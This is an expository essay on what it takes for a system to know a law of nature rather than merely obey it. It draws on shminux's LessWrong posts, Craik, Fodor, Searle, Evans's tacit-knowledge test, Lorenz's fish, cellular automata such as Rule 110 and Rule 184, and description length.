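# When a system knows a law: storage, internal models and the representation of an environment

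## The question, and the argument for a smaller model inside the system

Every physical thing behaves according to the laws of nature, and a few also contain some description of those laws. A physics textbook contains one, and so does a physics student, in the connections of the brain. Philosophers of science, psychologists, control engineers and AI researchers have all asked what it takes for such a description to amount to knowledge. They ask where in a system the law must be located, in what form, and what the system must be able to do with it. One answer is that a system knows a law only if part of the system works as a smaller model of the world and contains the law.

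A stone dropped from a cliff is a *system*, meaning a bounded part of the world that has internal states (such as temperature and spin) and exchanges influences with what lies outside it. Its *environment* is everything outside that boundary that affects the stone or is affected by it, here mostly the Earth and the air. A *law* is a compact regularity that holds across many cases and lets someone work out one state of affairs from another. For example, near the ground and ignoring air resistance, any stone that has fallen for t seconds has dropped about 4.9t² metres. The stone *obeys* this law, in that its motion fits the formula, but nothing in the stone stands for the law. Someone who cut it open would find no part that corresponds to the time, the distance or the squaring.

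A ship carrying a chart of the coast obeys the laws of mechanics just as a stone does. The marks on the chart stand in the same relations to one another as the rocks and headlands do, so a navigator can measure out a course on it before the ship sails. If we count the crew and their papers as parts of the ship, the chart is an *internal model*, which means a set of states inside a system whose relations or changes stand for those of something else. The chart alone records one particular coast and no law. If the ship also carries a rule for calculating the height of the tide from the positions of the moon and the sun, it *encodes* a law as well, because one of its parts has an arrangement that stands for a regularity and can help cause what the ship does next, such as waiting an hour before crossing a sandbar.

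A network that predicts the paths of planets is harder to classify. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits until it could forecast the paths of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a transformer did learn a force-based, Newtonian model when it had a few extra built-in assumptions and could use only a short stretch of past positions. Good forecasts alone therefore do not show whether a network has the law.

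When does a system know a law? The loosest answer is that it knows any law it obeys. A stone then knows gravity, and the word "know" no longer distinguishes a physicist from a pebble. A stricter answer requires storage, meaning that the law must exist inside the system in some form. A ship would meet this standard even if its tide rule were locked in a chest and the key were lost. So would a network if an outside researcher could find Newton's law in its activity, even if its outputs never depended on that law. The strictest answer requires an encoding that the system can use, so that it affects what the system predicts or does. The ship meets this standard once the rule lies open on the chart table. Storage and use are easy to confuse because they go together in a competent navigator.

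### The argument in steps

*Physics has laws, the Universe might not* (shminux, 2018) contains a short argument for putting the law in a model inside the system. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum mostly about reasoning and AI, by a member now displayed as Shmi. The post responds to a Quanta Magazine article whose headline denied that there are any laws of physics, and to a physics blog that had attacked the article. shminux warns that the thinking in the post is "very raw". The argument runs as follows, with one step spelled out that shminux left implicit.

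1. To call the universe lawful is to claim that someone who knew the law could work out, with some accuracy, what they will observe later from what they observe now. Laws imply predictability.
2. An observer can make such a prediction only by having a model of the observed universe inside and using it.
3. The observer is a part of the universe.
4. So the model sits in a part of the universe that is smaller than the whole.
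5. A model earns the name "law" when an observer can reuse it, getting good predictions from it again and again in circumstances that are similar but slightly different.
6. So predictability implies laws as well, and the laws in question are reusable models inside observers.

"Model" is a broad term in step 2. The simplest example shminux gives is a caveman's: "Raarg hold rock. Raarg let go. Rock fall". The next is the statement that objects accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared, followed by Einstein's equation, which relates the curvature of spacetime to the energy and stress in it. All three apply to the same rock, but they differ in how many other cases they cover. Raarg's rule works tolerably well for spears, badly for smoke, and not at all for the moon's orbit. Reuse therefore comes in degrees. The phrase about similar circumstances hides a lot of complexity, as shminux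 concedes, and the post doesn't specify how much reuse turns a model into a law.

The fourth step is the implicit one, and a later note, *shminux's shortform*, makes it explicit. The note describes agents as durable patterns in the world and suggests that someone who knew what to look for might find a "mini-universe" inside such an agent. This would be a rough copy of the world, though usually of only a small part of it. On this view, the laws of physics are a concise description of what the models in many different agents have in common. A tiny agent may be limited in how accurate a model it can contain, and truly random parts of the world would look like miracles to it.

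The definitions already contain much of the conclusion. The 2018 post defines predictability as the ability of an observer inside the universe to infer a future state to an accuracy the observer finds acceptable. It defines laws as reusable models that are part of the observer and make the universe appear predictable, so anyone who accepts that definition has already placed laws inside observers. The remaining claim about the world is mainly step 2, which shminux supports with examples but no argument. One could doubt it, since perhaps a creature can get by on a habit that happens to suit its surroundings, with nothing inside it worth calling a model.

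The words about acceptable accuracy also imply that the same sea would be lawful for a fisherman who wants the tide to the nearest foot and lawless for an engineer who wants it to the nearest millimetre. That is harmless as an account of what the two of them know about the sea, but hard to accept as an account of what laws are.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

That difference matters because people can draw two conclusions from the steps. The modest conclusion is that a system inside the universe knows laws only through models it contains. The strong one is that laws exist only in such models, so a universe without observers would have no laws.

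In 2018 shminux wrote that objective laws of the universe "might well be" real, but that positing them would be a further step in modelling, potentially useful but not part of a minimal account. This is why the title includes "might not". By the time of the shortform note, shminux had dropped this caution. When another user asked whether the thesis was that the laws of physics exist only in the mind, shminux answered "Yes!" and added that causal factors and explanations are in the mind too.

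The steps do not support that conclusion. A navigator knows a distant coast only through charts, but it does not follow that the coast exists only in the charts. One of the replies to shminux makes the same point about the word "law", which can refer to something in minds or something in the world. Laws in the first sense do not rule out laws in the second. A model can correspond to something outside it even though it need not.

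Another reply is that the strong conclusion leaves more facts unexplained. Planets orbited the sun before there were any minds to picture them doing so. On the ordinary view, the laws and the initial conditions may be brute facts, meaning facts with no further explanation, and everything else follows from them. Without the laws, every pattern in nature becomes a separate brute fact. shminux, who doesn't find the notion of brute facts useful, thinks "coincidence" is the wrong way to look at these patterns. Observers exist, so the world must be somewhat predictable from the inside, or life would never have been possible. In shminux's view, the better question is why the world allows a partial, lossy compression of itself at all. The only answer shminux could offer was anthropic, meaning that it appeals to the fact that someone is here to ask.

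That answer explains too little. The critic pointed out that the world contains far more order than observers require. If the visible universe had arisen as a chance fluctuation, one galaxy or even one star would have been enough. The extreme version of this idea is the Boltzmann brain, which assembles itself by chance in empty space. In response, shminux cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that nobody can coherently believe they are such a brain, since it would have no reason to trust its own thoughts. Carroll's argument may well rule out the Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't explain why the world has more order than observers need.

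The argument also depends on that order itself. In step 5, a model becomes a law because its predictions keep coming true in new cases, which depends on the environment as much as on the model. Whatever in the environment makes Raarg's rule work on the next rock was there before Raarg. Philosophers dispute whether it governs events or is only a pattern in them, but the modest conclusion doesn't depend on which view is right.

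### Objections to the first step

Several of the commenters on the 2018 post went for the link between laws and predictability, and two of their objections do real damage.

One of them describes a hypothetical short computation that produces a random universe. Someone outside who knows the program has a compact rule that fixes everything that happens, but an inhabitant sees only noise and finds nothing like a law of nature. So whether laws exist, viewed from outside, is a different question from whether anyone can observe them from inside. Chen (2024), in *Laws of Physics*, likewise separates what laws are from how anyone gains access to them. A defender of step 1 could reply that an inhabitant who somehow did know the program would be able to predict. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "predictable" from what an observer can predict with the model it has to what some possible knower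 could predict.

Conversely, an observer could make successful predictions for a while with no rule behind them. An infinite random sequence contains every finite sequence somewhere, as another commenter noted, including a complete representation of any finite universe, and the observer could be in an orderly stretch of it. Neither that commenter nor shminux thought this a useful explanation of the actual world, but shminux had proposed a small experiment along these lines. It would start with a string of random numbers as a toy universe, treat a sub-sequence as the observer, and check whether anything like a reusable pattern appears. The sequences shminux went on to try had 1,024 samples. A critic found the idea of a universe "without preset laws" strange, because even a uniform distribution over strings of length n has a short, exact description, which functions as a probabilistic law.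 This seems to stretch the word "law", since a law should help in working out one digit from another and a uniform distribution doesn't. But the critic is right that anyone who builds a toy universe has to specify it somehow, and so can never watch laws emerge from no specification at all.

The other damaging objection concerns what "predictable" means. If it means that most of the predictions observers have actually made came true, then a run of lucky guesses would make a universe lawful, and a perfectly regular universe in which nobody had yet predicted anything would not qualify. The obvious repair is to say that if observers had made many more predictions, most would have come true. But that is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances, and it is hard to explain what makes such a claim true without appealing to laws. The definition would then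 be circular, because it explains laws by predictability, predictability by counterfactuals, and counterfactuals by laws. The commenter who raised the problem acknowledged that one can also start from counterfactuals and derive laws from them, but the hope was to explain both in terms of something less mysterious.

Both objections count against defining a law by predictability, but they count much less against the claim about knowledge. Someone who takes laws for granted, as working physicists do, can still ask where the law is inside a successful predictor and how it got there. The same commenter points out that people also use laws to infer the past, as when astronomers date an ancient eclipse. This smaller correction is easy to accept, so "prediction" in the steps should cover working out one state from another in either direction.

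### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of a working model in the head is several decades older than LessWrong. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik hypothesized that thought works by imitating the processes it is about.

The imitation has three stages. A person translates some outside process into symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into outside events, for instance by building a bridge to the design or recognising that a forecast has come true. Machines go through the same stages. Craik's best example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers that adds together oscillations of different frequencies to produce a movement that closely follows the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it is a model on Craik's definition because it has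 a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it is a physical thing that works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. It also shows that an encoded law need not be a sentence or an equation that somebody reads, since the regularity of the tides is encoded in the arrangement of the machine's moving parts.

For shminux, the model must be small because it is part of the observer, who is part of the universe. For Craik, being small is what makes a model worth having. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank because that was cheaper and more convenient than testing a full-size ship. Similarly, an engineer can work out in thought whether a bridge will hold, without building one bridge after another and sending a train over each. Craik argues that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own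 possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise.

Craik's mention of the organism's own actions goes beyond the 2018 post. His organisms use the model to decide what to do, while the post's observers only watch and forecast. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis that builds a theory of mental representation on Craik's work, takes from him the ideas that mental models resemble their targets in structure, that their core function is prediction, and that the brain is a regulator. *What are mental models?* traces the notion back further, to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of the premises and experimenting on it in the mind.

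Craik reached something close to the modest conclusion and was not tempted by the strong one. He opened the chapter by taking the external world and causation for granted. He suggested that small models of large things are possible because the world consists of a few types of basic unit in many combinations, so the same patterns recur in different materials. He thought this explained the similarities well enough without "objective universals", general patterns that exist in their own right. His view is a middle position in the later quarrel on LessWrong, where one of shminux's critics concluded that universals of some kind must exist.

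Craik admitted that there was scant evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology that nerves really do parallel outside events. He also acknowledged that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it has properties that the original lacks or lacks some that the original has. Similar structure is common even where nobody would look for knowledge. For example, a pool emptying and an electrified cat's fur losing its charge run in parallel, but neither knows anything about the other. Craik thought that inorganic matter lacks receptors and some means of communication between its parts, which suggests that a likeness has to be connected to something before it can be used.

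The argument for a smaller model inside the system therefore depends on four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that encoding a law involves more than obeying it. The second is that part of a system can hold a law that covers the whole system, including that part. The third is that some condition beyond likeness and storage makes what a system holds something it knows. The fourth is that success at prediction, control or reaching goals requires an internal model, rather than just a set of well-adapted habits.

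## Obeying a law and following an encoded one

Whether encoding a law takes more than obeying it depends partly on what a law is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the *governing* view, laws make things happen, so electrons repel one another because a law makes them. On the *descriptive* view, laws summarise what happens, and the law about electrons is a short, general statement that they repel one another.

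### What a law of nature is

The governing view is the older of the two, and everyday talk of planets "obeying" laws comes from it. Descartes and Newton could take such talk literally because they thought God had laid down the laws. Later defenders still think laws compel what happens, but they no longer attribute them to God. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, took a law to be a relation between two properties that requires anything with the first to have the second.

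The governing view makes good sense of explanation. If the law about electrons only summarizes every case of repulsion, it seems odd to cite it as the reason for any one case, since that case is part of what it summarizes. The governing view also separates laws from accidents. No lump of gold or enriched uranium is a mile across, but only the fact about uranium looks like a matter of law. A lump of gold that size just happens not to exist, whereas enriched uranium would explode long before a lump grew that large.

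A LessWrong essay, *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules*, argues that the governing view is close to nonsense. An ordinary rule is a piece of language, and something else enforces it, such as a programmer, a physical barrier or a police force. Nothing comparable enforces a law of nature, and it is hard to see how an abstract object could push an electron. No experiment could distinguish a universe in which electrons simply repel one another from one in which a law compels them to. The essay compares the title of "law" to a medal for bravery, which recognises a soldier's courage but doesn't explain it.

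A descriptive view still needs a way to distinguish laws from other true generalisations. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed the *best-system account*. The truths about the world that some language can express can be organised into different systems, each made up of chosen axioms and what follows from them. A system with every truth as an axiom would be as informative as possible but extremely complicated, while one whose only axiom is "Stuff happens" would be simple but almost empty. For Lewis, the laws are the axioms of the system that best balances simplicity against strength, meaning the amount of information it gives. The fact about uranium follows from nuclear physics, which any good system would include, whereas the fact about gold would need its own axiom and add very little information.

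Whether a statement counts as a law depends partly on the language used to state it. Suppose "F" is defined to apply to all and only the events that actually occur. The single axiom "everything is F" then looks very simple and rules out every other possible world, yet nobody would call it a law. Lewis excluded such axioms by requiring laws to be stated in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules* leaves the vocabulary open, so that there is one best system for quarks and another for prices and demand. A navigator's rule for the tides can then be a law in its own vocabulary, although physicists would not count it as fundamental.

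Neither view supports shminux's later claim that laws exist only in the mind. On the governing view the claim is false, because the laws were at work before there were any minds. The descriptive view comes closer to it. In the essay, the regularities are in the world, but their status as laws belongs to our description of it, because people single out the regularities that are useful for organising what they know. So part of what makes something a law may depend on us. But once someone has fixed a vocabulary and a standard of simplicity, there is a fact about which system is best, even if nobody has worked it out.

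On either view, the falling stone doesn't need a copy of the law inside it, even if the law governs its fall.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who argued that thinking is computation over inner symbols, used the planets to distinguish obeying a law from following an encoded one in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The planets conform to Kepler's laws, which describe the shape and timing of their orbits, but no representation of those laws helps cause their motion. When an organism follows a rule, Fodor held, a representation of the rule helps cause its behavior.

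The American philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar distinction in 1972 with an imaginary case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* reproduces. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, while boys at another learn it from a modern grammar. The two grammars allow the same sentences, so all the boys sound alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's behaviour, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it.

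Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, compare the planets with taxpayers. Written tax law causes people to pay certain amounts, whereas the planets make no use of the laws that describe their orbits. A driver who stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations is following the rule "if the light is red, stop". The same rule describes a driver who has never heard of the regulations and stops because he likes the colour, but he is not following it.

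Hahn and Chater conclude that a rule, in the sense that matters for explaining behaviour, is a *statement* of a regularity, not the regularity itself. A system can exploit a regularity without containing any statement of it. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", and a speaker might have an internal rule for this. But a speaker could also give each new verb the ending of the most similar-sounding verb already in memory. That would often work equally well, because verbs that sound alike tend to have similar past tenses. Hahn and Chater call models of this second kind "structure mirrors", which reflect the pattern in English without extracting it.

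So once we have found a regularity in what a system does, the hard part is to show that the system uses one particular statement of it. In the case of the Danish boys, someone who knew which school each boy attended could guess at the answer, but no amount of listening to their English would settle it.

### Tacit knowledge and the dog that catches balls

Quine's puzzle applies to Noam Chomsky's claim, made since the 1960s, that speakers know the grammar of their language although hardly any of them can state it. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of several equivalent sets of rules such a speaker was using. Another objection is that speakers may not have to know the rules of grammar to speak. A cyclist's movements as she rounds a corner fit a complicated set of equations, and nobody thinks she has to know the equations to stay upright.

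Chomsky answered that linguists should treat their rules as other scientists treat the things their theories postulate. If the best available explanation of what speakers do includes certain rules among their internal states, those rules are real and are causes. In *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, Slezak defends this position against the philosopher Michael Devitt, who distinguishes rules that a system represents and applies from rules that it merely embodies. Slezak considers the distinction largely verbal, because a brain that embodies a rule thereby represents it in the only sense that cognitive science needs. He also notes that Chomsky was willing to replace the word "know" with an invented one, "cognize".

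The American philosopher John Searle thought that this kind of explanation had lost touch with real causes. *The Explanation of Cognition* (Searle, 1997) uses the example of his dog Ludwig, who is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. A cognitive scientist might propose that Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule involving the angle at which the ball hits the wall, its speed, its elasticity and the drag of the air. This would be a sensible way to program a robot dog. But the proposal credits Ludwig with a lot of mathematics that he could never become aware of, and it leaves out that he is a conscious animal trying to catch a ball.

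Searle adds that if fitting a formula were enough, a stone falling off a cliff would also be a computer. It would match distance to time, and its hardware would be the stone, the earth and the air. The usual reply is that the stone contains no representations for a computation to work on. Searle accepts that this would be a good reply if anyone could say what makes something a representation, but he finds no satisfactory account in the literature.

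Searle lists eight features of following a rule, using the British rule of driving on the left. The rule must be a cause of the driving. It must also be that rule and no other, even if another would produce the same behaviour. In a British car, for example, "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" has the same effect, but in a French car it would put the driver on the right. The remaining features include a standard of success and failure for the driver, access to consciousness, and the freedom to break the rule or swerve round a pothole. Searle finds only the first two features clearly present in the standard explanations of Ludwig.

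Much of the list describes a rational adult obeying a traffic regulation, which is more than encoding a law requires. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor cannot choose to disobey, yet its moving parts encode the regularity of the tides. Only the two features that Searle allows matter here. The part of a system that holds a law should be a cause of what the system does, and there should be some reason to say that it holds this law and not another with the same results. An investigator could look for both without settling whether the system is conscious.

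### Looking for a shared cause

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, had proposed a way to look for them in 1981, well before Ludwig entered the debate. His test was whether a single internal state explains a whole family of performances. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's example of a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. A speaker might understand them through 100 separate states, one for each sentence, or through 20 states, one for each word. In the second case, the speaker would use two states to understand each sentence, and each state would be used for ten sentences.

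Both speakers would understand the same sentences, but Evans expected them to differ in how they learn and forget. A speaker with 20 states should be able to understand a new sentence made of familiar words. If illness destroys that speaker's grasp of one name, the speaker should lose all ten sentences containing it. If ten of the other speaker's 100 states failed at random, the chance that the ten lost sentences would all share a word is about one in 870 billion.

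The same reasoning applies to laws of nature. Imagine two sealed boxes that report how far a stone has fallen after any time from 0.1 to 10 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The first box contains a lookup table with 100 entries. The second squares the time and multiplies the result by 4.9. Both give the same output for every time, such as 44.1 metres for three seconds.

The two boxes respond differently when someone changes what is inside them. If someone erases the first box's entry for three seconds, it fails on that question and gets the other 99 right. If someone breaks the second box's squaring mechanism, so that the time passes through unchanged, its output for three seconds falls to 14.7 metres. Every other output is wrong too, except the one for one second, because one squared is one. If someone instead changes the 4.9 to 0.81, the second box gives all 100 correct distances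 for a stone falling on the Moon. Getting those distances from the first box would require rewriting the whole table.

Changing a component is better evidence than destroying it. If all the entries for long falls are on one sheet of paper, destroying that sheet will remove them all, even though no rule connects them. Evans's evidence from learning has a similar weakness. Suppose the first box also has an instruction to use the nearest entry whenever the exact time is missing. It could then answer 44.1 metres for 3.04 seconds, when the true figure is about 45.3. The box can therefore give a tolerable answer to a new question by using a rule for finding entries in a table, without containing the law of falling bodies. So an investigator has to specify which rule is in question before testing for it.

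The boxes also undermine an argument that Fodor made in 1968. Suppose that the best machine for imitating the way Ruth snaps her fingers follows a list of instructions. Fodor reasoned that like effects have like causes, so Ruth must tacitly know those instructions. But the two boxes produce the same effects, at least until someone opens them, through different causes. Imitation can therefore suggest a hypothesis about what is inside Ruth, but confirming it requires evidence about her own workings.

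A shared cause is not enough, because the stone has one. The Earth's pull explains every moment of every fall, and if it changed, all the falls would change together. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea in the 1980s, excluded the stone by requiring that the inputs and outputs represent something. The figures in the window of a box represent times and distances, but the position of a stone doesn't represent anything. However, Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that Davies didn't spell out what it takes for a state to represent something. The test therefore meets half of Searle's demand, since it shows how a rule can be a cause without being conscious but assumes that some states carry meaning.

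Davies also required the inputs that belong together to share some physical property, so that the system can send them down the same causal path. He thought neural networks fail this condition, because the pattern of activity for a word such as "coffee" varies with the words around it. Budding replies that in large language models it is enough for similar inputs to have *nearby* patterns, even if no two are identical. She cites an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered one stored association in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model's outputs changed for the original prompt and for rewordings of it. This is how the second box behaves, not the first. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and the experiment altered particular facts rather than laws of nature, but the method would work for a law too.

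Wright doubts that the test can show that a state has content. Someone could describe Evans's speaker by listing the meanings of the 100 sentences and adding that one physical state is involved in all the sentences containing a given name. The evidence doesn't require anyone to say that the state *means* what the name means. Likewise, a critic could call the part set to 4.9 in the second box "the part that scales the output" without mentioning gravity. That description is true, but it doesn't explain why the Moon setting works. A description that mentions gravity explains more when a single part plays the same role in the box that the strength of gravity plays in the fall, and the outputs are already about falling. This would be much harder to establish in a system less tidy than a box with two components.

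Wright suggests starting from the task. With a homing pigeon, for example, one would first work out a program that would get a bird home from what it can sense, then find out how real pigeons embody something like it. The parts of the program need not correspond one to one with parts of the bird. This seems a sensible warning for anyone who hopes to find a law in a brain or a large network as neatly as in the second box.

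### The tortoise and the applier

Encoding a law takes more than writing it down in the right place. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why. The Tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. Once Achilles has written it in his notebook, the Tortoise accepts it but still declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three with the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end.

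Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from premises to conclusion as one more premise. The same problem would arise for a box that contained only a slip of paper with the formula for falling bodies on it. The slip would do nothing by itself, and neither would a second slip with instructions for using the first. Eventually the box needs a mechanism that squares and multiplies without following instructions, such as a train of gears. Opponents of Chomsky have made a related point about language. If understanding English consisted in knowing English sentences about what English words mean, a learner would already have to understand English to use them.

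Every system that follows an encoded law must therefore have some part that obeys a law without encoding it. This narrows the disagreement between Devitt and Slezak. Devitt is right that representing a rule differs from embodying one, since someone can reset the 4.9 without touching the gears. But no system could represent *all* the rules it works by, so it would be a mistake to require that.

Carroll's regress also suggests a reply to another of Wright's complaints. A theory that derives the meanings of Evans's 100 sentences from their words needs 21 axioms, one for each of the 20 words and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Evans's speaker has only 20 states, and Wright takes the missing state as a sign that Evans has misread the axioms. But perhaps the speaker doesn't need a separate record of how words combine, if the way the 20 states are arranged in the speaker makes them combine.

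### Lorenz's fish

If a working part can encode a law without text or symbols, perhaps a whole body can too. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that the shape and movements of a fish reflect the physics of water. A fish's fins suit the water before it hatches. Lorenz regarded such adaptation as a way of gaining knowledge, in which natural selection builds information about the environment into the animal.

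The fish does more than obey the physics of water. Moving water also smoothed the pebbles in the same river, but a pebble's shape doesn't help it do anything. A fish has its shape because earlier fish with slightly better shapes wasted less effort on drag and left more offspring. The physics of water therefore helps explain why the shape exists, and the shape helps cause what the fish does. An engineer who knew nothing about rivers could learn something about water by studying the fish.

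The fish passes one part of Evans and Davies's test, because its streamlined body is a shared cause of every dart and turn. It fails the condition that Davies added, because the body doesn't take in one state of affairs and give out a representation of another. The body's shape solves a problem in the physics of flow, but no separate part of the fish represents that problem. Hahn and Chater's term "structure mirror" seems a good name for the shape, although they were writing about verbs. Lorenz's word "knowledge" is too strong for a fin if knowing a law means being able to use it to work something out.

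The fish's nervous system may well hold something adjustable that the animal uses to predict how far a flick of its tail will carry it, and that would be a candidate for an encoded law. The outline of its body is not a candidate, because it has no part that can be reset. If the second box gives wrong distances for the Moon, someone can correct all of them by resetting one part. If a fish's outline suits a new liquid badly, only natural selection can improve it, by changing the shape of the fish's descendants over many generations.

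## How a part can hold the law of the whole

The argument for a smaller model requires part of a system to hold a law that covers the whole system, including that part. A part has fewer possible states than the whole, so it can't copy everything going on in the whole at one moment. But having fewer states doesn't prevent it from holding the whole's law, as a toy universe with few enough states to count shows.

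The toy universe is a ring of 1,000 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every tick, all the cells update together. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, which makes the ring an *elementary cellular automaton*. Three cells in a row have eight possible patterns, from 000 to 111. Together with the starting values, a table listing the next value for each pattern determines everything that happens on the ring. This table is the law of the toy universe, and it takes eight bits to write down.

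There are 256 possible tables. Under the one called Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a long enough row of cells and the right starting pattern. So a universe with an eight-bit law can contain computers that could in principle make predictions about the universe around them.

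### The state does not fit, but the law does

The ring has 2^1000 possible states, and a stretch of 100 neighbouring cells has 2^100. Whatever state the stretch is in now, the other 900 cells could be in any of 2^900 arrangements, a number with 271 digits. If the stretch is instead treated as a record of an earlier moment, some of its states might correspond to only a few earlier ring states and others to more, but the average is still 2^900.

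Breuer proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or stochastic. The result also holds for systems with infinitely many states. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates it, there are always at least two states of the whole that look the same within the observer, so the observer can't distinguish them.

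A part can copy the state of the whole if the whole is very regular, but not in general. Suppose the pattern on the ring repeats every 100 cells. Each repeat has the same neighbours as every other, so the pattern will still repeat at every later step, and anyone who knew this could read the state of the whole ring from any 100 consecutive cells. But only 2^100 of the 2^1000 ring states repeat in this way.

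The law fits easily, since its table needs only eight of the 100 cells. The table also applies to the cells that hold it. This doesn't start a regress, because the table lists what any cell does in each pattern, not the value of any particular cell. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) uses a similar device, in which a machine simulates a copy of itself from a written list of rules. Where the list might seem to need a copy of itself, it instead has a short instruction to write down a bit of the program, and the machine supplies the bit when it carries out the instruction.

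*The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) extends the idea to tiles that can only go next to certain other tiles. It constructs a set of these tiles in which large square blocks behave exactly as single tiles do. Each block contains the law of the whole tiling, because the pattern of tiles in one area of the block carries out a computation that reads its own program from that same area.

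A stretch of the ring that only stored the eight bits would still need something to apply the rule, like the slip of paper in Lewis Carroll's regress. Under Rule 110, an interpreter that could do this would probably need far more than 100 cells. A longer ring could hold one, and the ring's law would still take only eight bits.

### Description length

Suppose someone outside the ring records it for 10,000 ticks. With one bit for each cell at each tick, the record is 10 million bits long. An interpreter that applies the rule can reproduce the same history from the rule (8 bits), the starting state (1,000 bits) and the number of ticks (14 bits). Even if the interpreter took 10,000 bits, it and its inputs together would be about 900 times shorter than the record. Doubling the number of ticks would add 10 million bits to the record but only one bit to the inputs.

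The *description length* of an object is the number of bits it takes to specify it in a given language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen general-purpose computer. No procedure can calculate this for every string, but the length of any program that produces the string is an upper limit on its complexity. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned description length into a way of choosing between theories. His method adds the bits needed to state a theory to the extra bits needed to recover the data from it, and favours the theory with the smallest total. This is close to David Lewis's balance of simplicity and strength, with both measured in bits.

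Nearly all of the short description is the starting state, and most starting states can't be shortened much. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. A 100-cell stretch can therefore hold the ring's law without having room for the ring's history, even in compressed form.

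An unusually simple start can be described in few bits. If the ring begins with a single 1, ten bits are enough to specify its position, and the rule, the start and the number of ticks take 32 bits in total. A stretch of 100 cells can store those 32 bits. In one sense it would then contain the entire history of its universe, although it would still have to compute that history.

### Why the rule gives no head start

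Working it out takes time. The ring updates 1,000 cells at every tick, and the stretch is only 100 of them. Even if each update in the stretch could simulate one cell of the ring, the stretch would need ten ticks to simulate one, so after the ring had run for 10,000 ticks, the simulation would have reached only tick 1,000. Information from the rest of the ring would also arrive late. Influence travels at most one cell per tick, and the farthest cell is 450 cells from the nearer end of the stretch, so any information about that cell would be at least 450 ticks old when it reached the stretch.

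*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) argues more generally that no machine with a fixed time limit can simulate itself within that limit, because simulation always takes extra time. If one could, someone could make it compute its own answer in time to give the opposite one, which is a contradiction.

A part can predict the ring's future state before the ring reaches it only if the rule allows a shortcut. Under Rule 184, for example, the 1s behave like cars on a circular road. At each tick, a car moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise stays where it is. Cars never appear or disappear, so a part that stores the number of cars, which takes ten bits, can give the number a million ticks from now without simulation. If there are fewer than 500 cars, the traffic jams eventually clear. After that, every car moves at every tick, and the ring returns to the same state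 every 1,000 ticks. The constant number of cars and the eventual 1,000-tick cycle both follow from the eight-bit table, but a part could store the table without having derived either.

Scientists routinely rely on shortcuts like this. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, treat the search for them as a trade-off between accurate predictions and the amount of measurement and computing required. A scientist chooses a simplified state, a rule for how it changes, and a way of reading off the quantity of interest. In their example of a flock of birds, the full state has six numbers for each bird, three for position and three for velocity, but someone who only wants to predict where the centre of the flock will be may need far fewer. The theory of minimal predictive states deals with how much detail a predictor can discard without losing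 accuracy.

### Contained and compressed

A model can therefore be "smaller" than the thing it models in two ways. It can be *contained*, meaning it is part of that thing, or *compressed*, meaning it takes fewer bits than a full record of it. For example, a stretch of the ring that copies the next 100 cells one by one is contained in the ring but compresses nothing, while a notebook outside the ring that holds the rule and the starting state is compressed.

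The argument from shminux shows only that an observer's model is contained in the world it models, whereas Craik's case for small models has more to do with compression. The two are connected because a contained model of the whole world must usually be compressed to fit. But a contained model of a small part of the world need not be compressed, so we need a further argument to show that a system knows something only if it has compressed it.

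### Does knowledge require compression?

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a test of this kind. A system *memorises* if its description gets longer as it produces more outputs. It *knows* if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't shorten the description of the other.

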